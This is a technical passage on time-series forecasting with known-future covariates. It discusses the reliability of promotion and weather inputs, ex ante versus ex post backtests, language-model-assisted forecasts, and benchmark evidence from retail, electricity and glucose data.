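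Several methods leave most of the numerical work to a forecasting model. Ashok and colleagues gave the language model a finished numerical forecast and asked it to correct only what the text affects, as human forecasters have long done in judgmental adjustment. Correcting Chronos-Large's median forecast improved GPT-5.2's score from 0.271 to 0.167 but did not improve Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which was already 0.108. In *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026), a numerical model generates possible future paths and the language model plans over them instead of producing the numbers itself.

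To cut costs, Ashok and colleagues also used a very small model to rate the difficulty of each task and sent the hardest fifth to Llama-3.1-405B. The average score, where lower is better, fell from 0.592 to 0.316. It was 0.173 when the large model handled every task.

Another approach is to train one network on both text and series. *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting* (2026) connects Chronos to a text encoder so that the forecast can use both. But a model that has access to the text may not use it well. The 2.5-billion-weight version of *TimeBraid* (2026), a model for text and series, did only about as well as the best purely numerical model on the Context is Key benchmark.

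### How sure the forecast should be

A shop that orders stock by the 0.9 quantile needs a reliable range as well as a central forecast. The Context is Key score assesses the whole distribution, so the strong results are some evidence that the ranges are reasonable. But 25 samples are too few to show much about the extremes, and the texts are mostly definite, which makes them an easier test than a letter saying that the council "may" close the street.

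One remedy is to keep the numerical model's range. Ashok and colleagues had language models correct each of the numerical model's sample paths separately, which preserves the spread where the text is irrelevant. This version did best when the text affected only part of the forecast horizon, such as the three days of the road closure.

Ram, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *TSFM Meets LLM*, instead turn the text back into known-future covariates. A language model forecasts the target several times from the record and the text. Chronos-2 then receives the median of these forecasts as one column and their disagreement as another:

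$$c_{T+k} = \frac{\text{variance of the language model's forecasts for step } k}{\text{variance of the past record}}.$$

Suppose past coffee sales have a standard deviation of 15.6 packets. Then $c$ is 0.10 if the language model's forecasts for the first day of the closure have a standard deviation of 5, and 0.92 if they have a standard deviation of 15. In the past part of the table, the first column contains nearly exact copies of the next day's sales and the second is close to zero. Chronos-2 can therefore treat the first column as reliable when the second is low. Ram and colleagues also fine-tuned both models and report a mean absolute error up to 12% lower than that of leading numerical and language models.

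Ram and colleagues trained their system on text that a language model wrote for real series while it had access to the values to be forecast. This could teach the system to trust text too much. They found that the generated text matched the true future about as closely as real text did, and they tested the system on real text.

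## How reliable the future inputs are

How much weight a model should give a known-future covariate depends on who can change its value between the forecast origin and the day itself. If the council writes to a shop that it "may" close the street, the shop will treat the closure as uncertain. The shop's promotion calendar doesn't record that kind of uncertainty. It shows a 1 for the second Thursday whether the shop has already printed the leaflets or the manager is still considering the offer, so the model receives the same input in both cases.

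### Five kinds of advance knowledge

Calendar facts are the most reliable future inputs. Weekdays and the date of Easter follow fixed rules, so they don't change between the forecast and the day itself. Other calendar entries rarely change, though a government may occasionally declare an extra public holiday a few weeks ahead.

Organisations that announce schedules, such as timetables, football fixtures and roadworks, may revise them. The schedules usually become more reliable as the date approaches, because most changes happen well in advance. Tomorrow's entry in a fixture list is more likely to be correct than next month's.

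A shop controls its own decisions, such as promotions, but it may change them in response to the sales it is trying to forecast. The manager may bring a coffee promotion forward if coffee sells badly in the first week, or cancel it if stock runs low. The list of promotions that took place then contains information about sales after the forecast origin, while the original plan does not.

The expected behaviour of other people is harder to know in advance. Suppose customers can reserve coffee for collection, and by Sunday evening they have reserved 12 packets for the second Saturday. By that Saturday the figure is 40. Only the 12 is known on Sunday evening, but a shop's database often keeps only the final count.

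Forecasting blood glucose for people with diabetes depends heavily on behaviour, because meals raise glucose and insulin lowers it. In *Evaluating Time-Series Foundation Models and Multimodal Dietary Context for CGM Forecasting* (2026), adding meal information to a forecaster that had only glucose readings reduced the root mean squared error by about 3% overall and by about 15% in the period after meals. As with promotions, the gain was largest around the event. These figures come from recorded meals. A planned meal may be late, larger than expected or skipped, so a forecast that relies on the plan should gain less.

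Even records of past behaviour are rough. *Learning Absorption Rates in Glucose-Insulin Dynamics from Meal Covariates* (2023) notes that people often record mealtimes only approximately, and its simulations imitate this by shifting the recorded times by five minutes on average. *MetaboNet-Bench* (Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for type 1 diabetes, fills gaps of up to twelve hours after a carbohydrate entry with zeros, so a snack the patient forgot to log counts as no food.

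Some forecasting models receive estimates of future inputs. The estimates given to the network in *PhysioSeq2Seq* (2026) include how much insulin will still be active in the body at each future step. Part of that amount is predictable when the forecast is made, since insulin already injected keeps working for hours.

Forecasts of other variables, such as the weather, are also known-future covariates. On Sunday the shop knows the forecast for Saturday, but not how far off it will be. The typical error grows with the number of days ahead.

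### Ex ante and ex post forecasts

*Forecasting with regression*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, defines ex ante forecasts as those that use only information available in advance. *Ex ante forecasts*, an encyclopedia entry by Gass and Harris (2001), gives a stricter definition that allows no knowledge of the period to be forecast. Taken literally, that would rule out even knowing the weekday. The textbook's definition suits known-future covariates better because it allows any information the shop has on file on Sunday evening.

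An ex post forecast uses covariate values recorded later, such as the promotions that took place, but it must not use recorded target values from the forecast period. If the model takes yesterday's sales as an input, it must use its own forecasts for that input after the first day. Using the recorded sales would turn one fourteen-day forecast into fourteen one-day forecasts.

The ex post error comes from the model and from noise, and the gap between it and the ex ante error comes from unreliable inputs. If the gap is large, the shop should improve its planning before it tries a better network. An ex post test is a legitimate way to diagnose errors, but it becomes leakage when an analyst presents the result as the accuracy the shop can expect in use.

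### Keeping old versions of the plan

Many backtests become ex post by accident, because a calendar with one value per day loses the old value when someone changes it. To reproduce what the shop knew at the time, the database has to store both the date each entry applies to and the date someone made the entry.

| Day concerned | Entry made on | Promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 14 March | Wednesday 11 March | Yes |
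| Thursday 19 March | Monday 16 February | Yes |
| Thursday 19 March | Tuesday 17 March | No |

For a forecast from Sunday 8 March, the program should take each day's latest entry made on or before 8 March. These entries show no promotion on the 14th and one on the 19th. An ordinary calendar consulted in April would show the opposite.

A promotion eleven days away is less certain than one tomorrow, so each training example should use the version of the schedule that was available that far ahead. The analyst can add a column for how far ahead each entry is, which lets the model give near entries more weight than distant ones. Archived weather forecasts should include their publication times, because a forecast that starts from midnight's measurements appears some hours later, and a backtest that issues a load forecast at one in the morning can't use it.

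### Three borderline inputs

Many retail datasets have an "open" column that is 1 on days when the shop traded and 0 on days when it didn't. The shop's managers know about Christmas Day and a planned refurbishment in advance, but not about a burst pipe. If the column records what happened, a backtest will correctly forecast zero sales on the day of the burst pipe, even though no one could have predicted the closure.

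A few unexpected closures can distort the score. Suppose the shop normally sells 100 packets a day with a standard deviation of 10, and closes unexpectedly on three days a year. Missing those closures adds about 82 to the mean squared error over the year, nearly as much as the ordinary noise variance of 100. A model that receives the "open" column would have a root mean squared error of about 10, while a live forecast would have one of about 13.5. The analyst can avoid this by putting planned closures in a known-future column and actual closures in a past-only one, so that the model can account for zeros in the sales record without seeing future closures that weren't planned.

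A backtest is ex post if it uses measured temperatures for the days being forecast in place of weather forecasts. Suppose electricity demand rises by 300 megawatts per degree on hot days, other causes add an error of 400 megawatts, and the weather forecast is typically off by 1.5 degrees. The weather error causes a demand error of 450 megawatts, for a combined error of $\sqrt{400^2 + 450^2} \approx 602$ megawatts. A backtest with measured temperatures would show an error of 400 megawatts, about a third too low.

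An automatic insulin pump records its own deliveries precisely, but Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, explain that one common controller, Control-IQ, can suspend insulin when it predicts low glucose. A model given the recorded insulin for the next hour in a backtest would therefore also get a strong hint that glucose was falling. For their warnings on clinical data, they gave the models only recorded history. They supplied a future insulin plan only in a simulator, where they could set the plan themselves.

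### When one promotion in five falls through

In the earlier shop example, every promotion in the calendar took place. Suppose instead that the shop announces promotions on a random 10% of days, that only 80% of them take place, and that it never runs an unannounced promotion. As before, it sells an average of 100 packets on an ordinary day, with a standard deviation of 10, and a promotion adds 40.

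A historical model can't predict the dates, so it forecasts 103.2 packets every day, with a root mean squared error of 14.8. A model trained on past announcements learns that an announced day brings 0.8 × 40 = 32 extra packets on average. It forecasts 132 on those days and has an error of 11.2. A model trained on actual promotions learns the full effect of 40. When the shop feeds it announcements, it forecasts 140 on announced days and has an error of 11.5. The same model would have an error of 10 in a backtest that uses actual promotions over the forecast horizon.

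Let $r$ be the share of announced promotions that take place. The three models' mean squared errors exceed the noise variance of 100 by

$$\underbrace{160\,r(1-0.1r)}_{\text{history alone}}, \qquad \underbrace{160\,r(1-r)}_{\text{trained on announcements}}, \qquad \underbrace{160\,(1-r)}_{\text{trained on actual promotions}}.$$

| Promotions that take place | History alone | Trained on announcements | Trained on actual promotions |
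|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 80% | 14.8 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| 50% | 13.3 | 11.8 | 13.4 |
| 20% | 11.5 | 11.2 | 15.1 |

When the promotion calendar is less than about 51% reliable, the model trained on actual promotions does worse than a model without the calendar. The model trained on announced promotions never does, because it learns to give the calendar less weight as the calendar becomes less reliable.

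Promotions that don't take place affect the forecast's ranges more than its averages. On an announced day, the model trained on actual promotions forecasts 140 packets, with an 80% range of 127 to 153. Sales almost never fall in that range when the promotion doesn't take place, so the range contains the outcome on only 0.8 × 80% = 64% of announced days. A correct 80% range would run from about 100 to 152 packets.

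A pretrained model learns a covariate's effect from the past rows in its input, so choosing those rows takes the place of choosing training data. In a simulation by Choi and colleagues, Chronos-2's error rose to 1.26 when an accurate covariate became unrelated to the target without warning. When the covariate had been unrelated in the past as well, the error stayed at 0.80 with the same future values. Two statistical models fitted to the records with the accurate past had errors of 1.21 and 1.24, almost as high as Chronos-2's, so the problem is not limited to neural networks. Any method that estimates a covariate's reliability from past data will misjudge it when that reliability changes without warning.

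The past rows of the shop's known-future column should therefore contain old announcements, including the cancelled ones. The promotions that took place can go into a second, past-only column, so the model can still account for sales staying at 100 on a day with an announced promotion.

### Load forecasts with inexact inputs

*Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, October 2026) varied the quality of the future inputs to electricity demand forecasts. The study used five years of hourly demand from each of three sources: the grid operators of New England (2015–2019) and California (2021–2025), and an anonymous North American utility (1987–1991). The models forecast one day ahead over a final test year. All three datasets include temperature. California's also has solar and wind generation, and New England's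 has the dew point and the operator's day-ahead estimate of demand.

To imitate imperfect forecasts, Kaljevic and colleagues fitted an ARIMA model to each covariate and measured the standard deviation of its errors, $\sigma_i$. They then added random noise with standard deviation $\lambda\sigma_i$ to the covariate's true future values. The input is exact at $\lambda = 0$, and at $\lambda = 1$ its errors are about as large as those of a model that predicts the covariate from its own past. They exempted New England's demand estimate because it is already a forecast.

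The table gives the mean absolute errors of Chronos-2 after fine-tuning on each dataset.

| Dataset | No future inputs | Exact | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England | 464 | 230 | 267 | 337 | 986 |
| Anonymous utility | 63 | 45 | 50 | 59 | 131 |
| California | 567 | 479 | 523 | 590 | 866 |

Exact inputs cut the error by 51% in New England, 28% at the utility and 16% in California. Much of New England's gain probably comes from the operator's demand estimate, which is itself a forecast of the target. In California, where the gain was smallest, noise at level 1 made the model worse than one with no future inputs. Chronos-2 without fine-tuning lost its gain there at a lower noise level. Its error was 604 with history alone, 550 with exact inputs and 618 at noise level 0.5.

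TimesNet, a network that looks for repeating cycles and that Kaljevic and colleagues trained from scratch on each dataset, was less sensitive to noise in the future inputs. Its error in California rose only from 549 with exact inputs to 572 at level 1, and it beat Chronos-2 on all three datasets at that level. Kaljevic and colleagues suggest that random noise may affect regular cycles less than individual values, but they did not test this explanation. In California, Chronos-2 without any future inputs had a slightly lower error (567) than TimesNet at level 1.

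The "exact" column shows an ex post result, calculated with inputs known only after the fact. California's solar and wind figures are recorded generation, and its temperatures come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations. The other two datasets use measured temperatures. No operator has these values a day ahead, so an operator using real forecasts should expect a higher error than the 479 obtained with perfect foresight of the inputs.

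How much higher is hard to judge from added noise. Kaljevic and colleagues point out that real forecast errors can be biased and persist from hour to hour, whereas the errors they added are independent. A network can partly average out independent errors by smoothing over neighbouring hours, but smoothing doesn't help when a forecast is two degrees too warm all day.

However, the losses at the highest noise levels may exaggerate the harm from using real weather forecasts. A good weather service that is unsure about tomorrow forecasts something near the seasonal average, so its forecasts vary less than the weather, whereas recorded values with added noise vary more. In a linear model, taking a well-calibrated weather forecast at face value is no worse on average than ignoring it, but taking a noisy copy at face value is worse once its errors exceed the forecaster's initial uncertainty about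 the weather.

### Forecasts as a weather service issued them

The cleaner test uses archived forecasts. In *Weather-Informed Probabilistic Forecasting and Scenario Generation in Power Systems*, Zhang, Zandehshahvar and colleagues (2024) used forecasts that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had issued twice a day. They predicted the next 48 hours of demand in six zones of a grid in the central United States, along with the output of 286 wind farms and 376 solar farms. Each model received recorded weather for the past and the archived forecasts for the hours it had to predict.

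With the weather inputs, the Temporal Fusion Transformer's mean absolute error fell by 49% for demand, 40% for wind and 34% for solar, even though the weather forecasts were imperfect and coarse. They gave one value every six hours for each square of one degree of latitude and longitude, so Zhang and colleagues had to interpolate the hours in between. The test covered one week in each of nine months of 2019.

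The version without weather inputs lacked past weather as well as forecasts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the forecasts. The forecasts seem to have mattered most, though, because wind models with and without weather inputs were about equally accurate for the first five hours, after which those without them became much worse. The design of the model mattered too. From the same inputs, DLinear, a linear model, gained 31% on wind but only about 10% on demand, which doesn't vary linearly with temperature.

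### Feeding a model its own forecasts

No outside service forecasts the shop's customer count. The shop could forecast the count itself and enter the result as a known-future covariate. In theory this can't help an ideal model, because the forecast is calculated from a record the model already has. A weather service's forecast is different because it draws on satellites and measurements that are not in the shop's record.

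Real models are not ideal, so forecasting the covariate first could still help them use a relationship they would otherwise miss. Choi and colleagues tested this with five pretrained models on three real tasks: forecasting electricity demand with temperature as the covariate, wind power with wind speed, and shop sales with customer counts. In the direct method, the model received both histories and forecast both series. In the two-step method, the model then forecast the target again, treating its own median forecast of the covariate as known.

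The two-step method raised the scaled quantile loss in all fifteen combinations of model and task. It also made the ranges too narrow. For Chronos-2 on shop sales, the loss rose from 0.459 to 0.507, and the share of outcomes inside the 80% range fell from 76.5% to 37.4%. The ranges are too narrow because the model treats the forecast input as certain. Suppose each customer buys half a packet on average, the forecast of the customer count is typically wrong by 30, and other causes add a standard deviation of 10 packets. A model that treats the count as certain allows only for the 10, but the true standard deviation is $\sqrt{15^2 + 10^2} \approx 18$, so its 80% range would contain the outcome only 52% of the time.

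The remedy is to carry the covariate's uncertainty into the target forecast. Choi and colleagues drew 100 possible paths for the covariate, forecast the target once for each path and pooled the results. This improved on the single median path in every case. For Chronos-2 on shop sales, the loss fell to 0.469 and coverage recovered to 73.9%, but the direct method was still better. On wind power, four of the five models did better with pooled paths than with direct forecasting, by 2% at most. Even the single median path gave all five models a lower mean absolute error on wind power than direct forecasting did, perhaps because wind speed determines a turbine's output so closely. A shop that needs only a central forecast might therefore gain a little from the two-step method if its sales depend as closely on the covariate, but it shouldn't use the resulting ranges to order stock.

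Iterated networks such as DeepAR need a value for every covariate on every future day. A network can also learn to predict these values itself, along with the target. Davies (2024), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of predicting covariates in LSTM Networks*, tested this with covariates designed to be useful. Each was a copy of the target shifted one, two or three steps ahead, with varying amounts of noise. When all three are used, their last recorded values reveal the next three steps of the target. From the fourth step on, the network has to rely on its own predictions of the covariates.

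The table gives the symmetric percentage error (lower is better) for a small LSTM with no covariates and with all three. The last three columns differ in how closely the covariates correlate with the future values they copy.

| Dataset | Horizon | No covariates | Correlation 1 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 8 weeks | 12.8 | 9.6 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Hospital | 12 months | 17.5 | 13.5 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
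| Tourism | 24 months | 21.5 | 23.1 | 27.6 | 28.1 |
| Electricity | 168 hours | 34.1 | 36.2 | 33.8 | 31.5 |

Perfect copies helped over the two shortest horizons, but the gain on the hospital data disappeared when the correlation fell to 0.9. On tourism, where 21 of the 24 steps depend on predicted covariates, even perfect copies made the forecasts worse. The electricity figures are too erratic to interpret because the error without covariates was uncertain by about 2.4 points. Davies did not tune the networks, and a larger one might do better. Still, the covariates in this test were far more informative than a customer count would be, and the harm from having to predict them often outweighed their benefit.

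## How much accuracy improves in practice

The cleanest evidence comes from tests that run the same model with and without the covariates. For three pretrained models on public data, covariates reduced the error by about a tenth on average. On single tasks, the effect ranged from halving the error to increasing it by 15%. Unreliable covariates can cancel the benefit.

### One model, run twice

The benchmark fev-bench has 46 tasks with covariates, four of which have only static ones. Of the other 42, 30 include known-future covariates and 12 have past-only covariates. Shchur and colleagues ran Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS on all 42. Meyer and colleagues ran t0-alpha, the smaller of the two released t0 models, on the same 42 tasks and reported results separately for the known-future and past-only groups.

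| Model | Tasks | Skill without covariates | Skill with covariates | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | All 42 | 40.9% | 47.0% | 10% |
| TabPFN-TS | All 42 | 34.1% | 42.5% | 13% |
| t0-alpha | 30 with known-future covariates | 36.7% | 43.0% | 10% |
| t0-alpha | 12 with past-only covariates | 32.9% | 35.6% | 4% |

The last column follows from the definition of the skill score. Covariates reduced Chronos-2's quantile loss from an average of 59.1% of the seasonal naive forecast's loss to 53.0%, a drop of about 10%. Chronos-Bolt, an earlier model in the same family, has a skill score of 35.9% on these tasks. Covariates raised Chronos-2's skill score by 6.1 points, slightly more than its 5-point lead over Chronos-Bolt without them.

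The 13% average for TabPFN-TS includes twelve tasks on which it could not improve, because it received no past-only covariates and so had the same inputs in both runs. If its scores on those twelve tasks were identical, its loss on the other 30 fell by about 17%. TabPFN-TS also started with lower skill, which left it more room to improve.

All these tests remove a covariate's past rows as well as its future ones. Without the promotion column, a model can't anticipate the next promotion or account for earlier jumps in sales, so the gains combine both benefits. The smaller gain on past-only tasks suggests that the future rows provide much of the improvement, but those twelve tasks cover different subjects, such as Covid-19 cases and macroeconomic indicators. Yamaguchi and colleagues' test of CITRAS separates the two benefits more cleanly because it withheld only the future values.

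Related series helped much less when their future was unknown. On the 35 fev-bench tasks with several targets, Chronos-2's skill was 55.0% when it forecast the targets jointly and 54.4% when it forecast each one separately.

fev-bench shares seven of its eight authors with Chronos-2, so largely the same people chose the tasks and built the model that leads on them. This matters less for comparing one model with and without covariates than for ranking models, and the other two models, which different teams built, gained about as much. A more general concern is that Shchur and colleagues added public datasets partly because these came with covariates, and organisations tend to publish covariates that they expect to be useful. A company that adds whatever columns it has on file may gain less.

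### A few tasks supply much of the average

Meyer and colleagues report an average gain of 6.3 points on the 30 tasks with known-future covariates, with a 95% interval of 2.2 to 10.9 points. They calculated the interval with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the 30 tasks, with repeats, and averages each one. The interval reflects how much the result depends on the choice of tasks.

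The true uncertainty is probably larger because the bootstrap treats the 30 tasks as independent, although they come from only about eleven sources. Five tasks are electricity price series from a single benchmark, and three are the M5 shop sales at daily, weekly and monthly frequency. Seven tasks also use a single forecast origin, so the measured benefit of a holiday column in those tasks depends on which holidays fell in one period.

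Covariates reduced t0-alpha's error on 19 of the 30 tasks and increased it on 11. A fair coin gives at least 19 heads in 30 tosses about 10% of the time, so this count alone is weak evidence. The very large gains on some tasks are stronger evidence. Covariates cut the quantile loss by 51% on German electricity prices and by 43% on daily sales at the German drugstore chain Rossmann. These two tasks account for about 40% of the total improvement, measured on the logarithmic scale that underlies the skill score. On the other 28 tasks, loss fell by about 6.5% on average.

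Weather covariates raised the loss by 15% on an electricity series recorded every 15 minutes. On weekly and monthly M5 sales, covariates changed the loss by less than 2% in either direction.

### What separates large gains from small ones

An input reduces error if it affects the target, can't already be inferred from the history, has a long enough record to estimate its effect, and has accurate recorded values. The German price data meet all four conditions. The inputs are the grid operator's day-ahead forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output. Wind and solar power have low running costs, so a windy day pushes prices down, and past prices contain little information about tomorrow's wind. The dataset covers about six years of hourly values, and t0-alpha can use the latest eleven months. The past and future rows both contain the operator's forecasts, so the model learns how prices respond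 to inputs of the same quality as those it will receive.

Rossmann's data also fit, since the inputs are planned promotions, holidays and opening days for 1,115 shops, and the 48-day horizon is too long to infer from recent sales when the next promotion starts. Part of the 43% gain probably comes from the opening days, and a retailer would gain less in live use if that column also records unplanned closures.

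A numerical example helps explain the M5 result. Suppose a shop sells one packet of a product a day, and a holiday raises that day's sales by 20%. The weekly total rises from 7 packets to 7.2. If purchases are random and independent, the weekly total has a standard deviation of √7, or about 2.6 packets. By the earlier rule that an effect must exceed σ/√n, a separate estimate for that product would reduce the error only after about 175 such holidays. Pooling thousands of products reduces the number of holidays needed, but the effect still explains almost none of the variation in a single series.

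Monthly totals lose even more information. The food-assistance days among the M5 inputs recur every month, so each monthly total already includes them. The other M5 inputs in fev-bench are prices and calendar events, with no separate promotion calendar, so the M5 result is a poor guide to how much a promotion calendar helps.

The conditions explain why a gain can be zero, but an ideal model would ignore a useless input and never lose accuracy. t0-alpha does not always ignore useless inputs, since its accuracy fell on eleven tasks. Choi and colleagues' simulations suggest the same weakness, because irrelevant future values changed the forecasts of all five models tested. Meyer and colleagues list this weakness among the open problems and say that measuring it would need a dedicated benchmark.

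This explanation came after the results, and it would be easy to find an unmet condition for any disappointing task. Deliberately changing one condition is a stronger test.

### Moving the inputs in time

Meyer and colleagues ran such a test on the German prices. They kept the price history unchanged and shifted the two columns of forecasts, one for demand and one for wind and solar output, by up to 64 hours in either direction. The values and their usual range stayed the same, but each value was paired with the wrong hour.

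The loss rose smoothly with the size of the shift and had roughly doubled at 16 hours. The correctly aligned columns had cut the loss by 51%, so a forecast of tomorrow's wind that is misaligned by 16 hours is about as useful as no forecast. This is good evidence that the model links each price to the conditions in the same hour. It also means that a time-zone mistake when merging two data sources can lose much of an input's benefit without causing any visible failure.

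Meyer and colleagues also shuffled the hours of each column at random, over the past and the forecast horizon together. Shuffled columns gave worse forecasts than aligned ones, but better forecasts than no columns at all. The researchers attribute the improvement to information about the general level that survives the shuffling. This explanation is hard to accept, because the value paired with noon tomorrow now comes from a random hour of the past year and contains almost no information about tomorrow.

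Another possibility is that the network forecasts differently whenever it receives extra columns, whatever they contain. Choi and colleagues found that useless future values lowered the average error of two other pretrained models, although t0's error rose in their simulation. If this is the cause, part of the 51% has nothing to do with wind or demand. Comparing aligned columns with shuffled ones would then measure the contribution of the operator's forecasts more fairly. A shop could run the same check by shuffling its promotion dates.

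### Retail competitions

Forecasting competitions are often cited as evidence that covariates improve retail forecasts. *A study on Ensemble Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) lists the importance of explanatory variables among six findings of the M5 competition, but gives no figure for their effect. A competition like this is badly suited to measuring that effect, because every entrant received the same prices and event dates.

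The same problem affects the older competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests. Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, reviewed six competitions held between 2014 and 2018. Four concerned retail sales, one restaurant visits and one traffic on Wikipedia pages. They compared the leading entries with the seasonal naive forecast and with repeating the last value, but an entry can beat both without using a promotion calendar. They expected the record of upcoming reservations to be useful for forecasting restaurant visits, but did not measure the gain. The version of the restaurant dataset in fev-bench leaves the reservations out.

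Tests on two of these retail datasets isolate the effect of the covariates. Covariates improved t0-alpha's forecasts by 43% on Rossmann, but by less than 2% on weekly and monthly M5 data. On daily M5 data, adding inputs beyond the date features reduced the error of the neural network TiDE by 4%.

The level of detail may account for much of the difference. The Rossmann competition asked for the total sales of each shop, while M5 has 30,490 series, each for one product in one shop. Random variation largely cancels out in a shop's total, so the effect of a promotion or holiday is easier to see. Bojer and Meldgaard also place Rossmann among the highly aggregated Kaggle competitions. They describe sales of single products in single shops as a different kind of series, with little trend and little persistence from one day to the next. The coffee shop's forecast is for one product in one shop, but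 the shop sells about 100 packets of coffee a day, so the series is closer to Rossmann's totals than to sales of a typical slow-selling product.

Retailers with better data might gain more than M5 suggests. *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (2021) notes that other retail datasets may also include future weather conditions, product reviews and fuel prices. Of these, only weather has forecasts that a shop could readily use as a known-future covariate, and the gain would depend on their accuracy.

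### Electricity prices

Electricity markets provide the best evidence because several teams have tested different models on the same data. In 2021 Lago and colleagues published a benchmark of next-day prices in five markets. Olivares and colleagues used its data to test N-BEATSx, and Yamaguchi and colleagues used the same data to test CITRAS. The five price tasks in fev-bench also come from this benchmark.

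*Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022), a review of the field, repeats the best-known result from these data, that N-BEATSx had nearly 20% lower error than N-BEATS. Some of that improvement may come from N-BEATSx's extra components rather than the covariates. But Olivares and colleagues found N-BEATSx at most 5% more accurate than the benchmark's own models, which already used the covariates, so the covariates probably account for most of the 20%.

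Two comparisons isolate the effect of the covariates. In Germany, adding them to a simple autoregression cut its mean absolute error by 24%, and giving CITRAS their future values cut its squared error by 48%, or its root mean squared error by 28%. In Belgium, the same changes barely improved the autoregression and cut the squared error of CITRAS by only 10%. N-BEATSx also improved most in Germany and least in Belgium. Because this order holds for three very different models, it probably reflects the markets and their inputs more than the design of any network.

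Against these results, t0-alpha's 51% in Germany looks high. It is based on a different error measure and much less data. The fev-bench task has only 20 forecasts of 24 hours each, or 480 hours, while Olivares and colleagues used two full years for each market. They cite Lago and colleagues' complaint that most neural network studies of electricity prices used test periods that were too short and covered a single market. A few windy days with very low prices could change a 20-day average a lot. A reduction of about 25% to 30% is better supported for Germany.

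A more recent test, by the company Macrocosm, used only information available at the time of each forecast. It evaluated pretrained models on hourly electricity prices in Texas from January 2024 to May 2026, and the results appear in Meyer and colleagues' report on t0. The models made each forecast at 9 a.m. the day before, with 21 covariates available for demand, renewable output, power plant outages and weather. TimesFM-3 had a mean absolute error of $13.78 per megawatt-hour, compared with $16.76 for its predecessor TimesFM-2.5, which ignores covariates in its standard form, and $23.57 for repeating the latest complete day's prices. The 18% gap between the two TimesFM models reflects both the covariates and two generations of other changes.

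Lower error did not bring a proportional financial return in that test. Chronos-2's error was 41% below that of repeated prices, but a simulated trading strategy earned only 4% more with it, $14.6 million against $14.1 million. Macrocosm chose the best of five trading rules for each forecast after seeing the results, so even this difference is uncertain. Similarly, an error score does not measure how much a better forecast would reduce the coffee shop's shortages and waste.

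### When the future input is measured weather

Some of the most dramatic results come from tests in which the model receives the true future weather. Ansari and colleagues used Chronos-2 to predict a year of daily river flow in 1,582 German catchments, the areas of land that drain into each river. The history ran from 1970 to 1999, and the target was the year 2000. They scored the predictions with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

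$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average flow. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average flow every day scores 0. The median score was 0.15 from past flow alone and 0.68 when Chronos-2 also received rainfall, temperature and solar radiation for each day. At the median, the squared error therefore fell from 85% of the natural variation in flow to 32%.

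Most of the conditions hold strongly here. Rain drives river flow, last year's flow doesn't reveal this year's storms, and the record contains decades of rain. The fourth holds only because this is an ex post test, since nobody can forecast daily rainfall a year ahead. The result measures how well Chronos-2 converts weather into flow. Hydrologists call this kind of calculation rainfall–runoff simulation and use it to study catchments.

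A comparison of electricity demand forecasts for the Australian state of Victoria has the same limitation. Meyer and colleagues ran nine pretrained models on the last two months of 2024, and gave seven of them the holidays and the actual temperature of the day they were forecasting. Given three weeks of history, six of these seven had lower errors than both models without covariates. For example, Chronos-2's mean absolute error was 349 megawatts, against 477 for TimesFM-2.5, which had no covariates. The comparison is also between different models, so the covariates may not explain the whole difference in error.

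### History-only models that beat older models with covariates

Covariates do not always matter more than the choice of model. Across all 100 fev-bench tasks, the pretrained model TiRex beat the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), even though TiRex uses only the target's past and TFT was designed to use planned inputs. Shchur and colleagues trained TFT separately for each task. The table shows skill scores for quantile and median forecasts.

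| Model | Training | Skill, quantiles | Skill, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| TiRex | Pretrained | 42.6% | 30.0% |
| TFT | On each task | 32.2% | 20.5% |
| CatBoost | On each task | 23.0% | 23.7% |

TiRex's quantile loss was about 15% below TFT's, a bigger gap than the average gain from adding covariates to Chronos-2. A company choosing between TiRex and TFT for a varied collection of series should expect better forecasts from TiRex, without having to train a model.

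The result is much weaker evidence about the value of covariates. Fifty-eight of the 100 tasks have no covariates that change over time, so TFT had no promotion plan or weather forecast to use on them. TFT also learns best from many related series, but the dataset contains a single series in 34 tasks, although often with several targets. The ranking also depends on the measure. CatBoost, a library for gradient-boosted trees, did better than TFT on median forecasts and much worse on quantiles.

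Comparing Chronos-2 with TiRex is more informative because both are pretrained but only Chronos-2 accepts covariates. Their published scores on all 100 tasks and on the 42 with time-varying covariates are enough to calculate their scores on the other 58.

| Tasks | Chronos-2 | TiRex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 without time-varying covariates | 47.5% | 45.3% | 2.2 points |
| 42 with them, Chronos-2 given only history | 40.9% | 38.7% | 2.2 points |
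| 42 with them, Chronos-2 given the covariates | 47.0% | 38.7% | 8.3 points |

When both models use only history, Chronos-2 leads by the same small margin on both sets of tasks. With the covariates, its lead nearly quadruples. Both models are also less accurate on the 42 tasks than on the other 58 when they have only history, which makes sense if promotions, weather and similar influences cause part of the variation in those 42 tasks.

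Covariates do not always make up for a weaker model. On the 42 tasks, t0-alpha with covariates has a skill of 39.7%, just ahead of TiRex's 38.7% without them. The figure for t0-alpha is slightly low because its training data included some of the benchmark's datasets, such as M5, and fev-bench replaces a model's results on such tasks with those of Chronos-Bolt. Calculated from its own forecasts, t0-alpha's skill is about 41%. Its larger successor, t0-beta, whose training data excluded every dataset in the benchmark, reaches 46.2%. TimesFM-3 leads with 48.2%.

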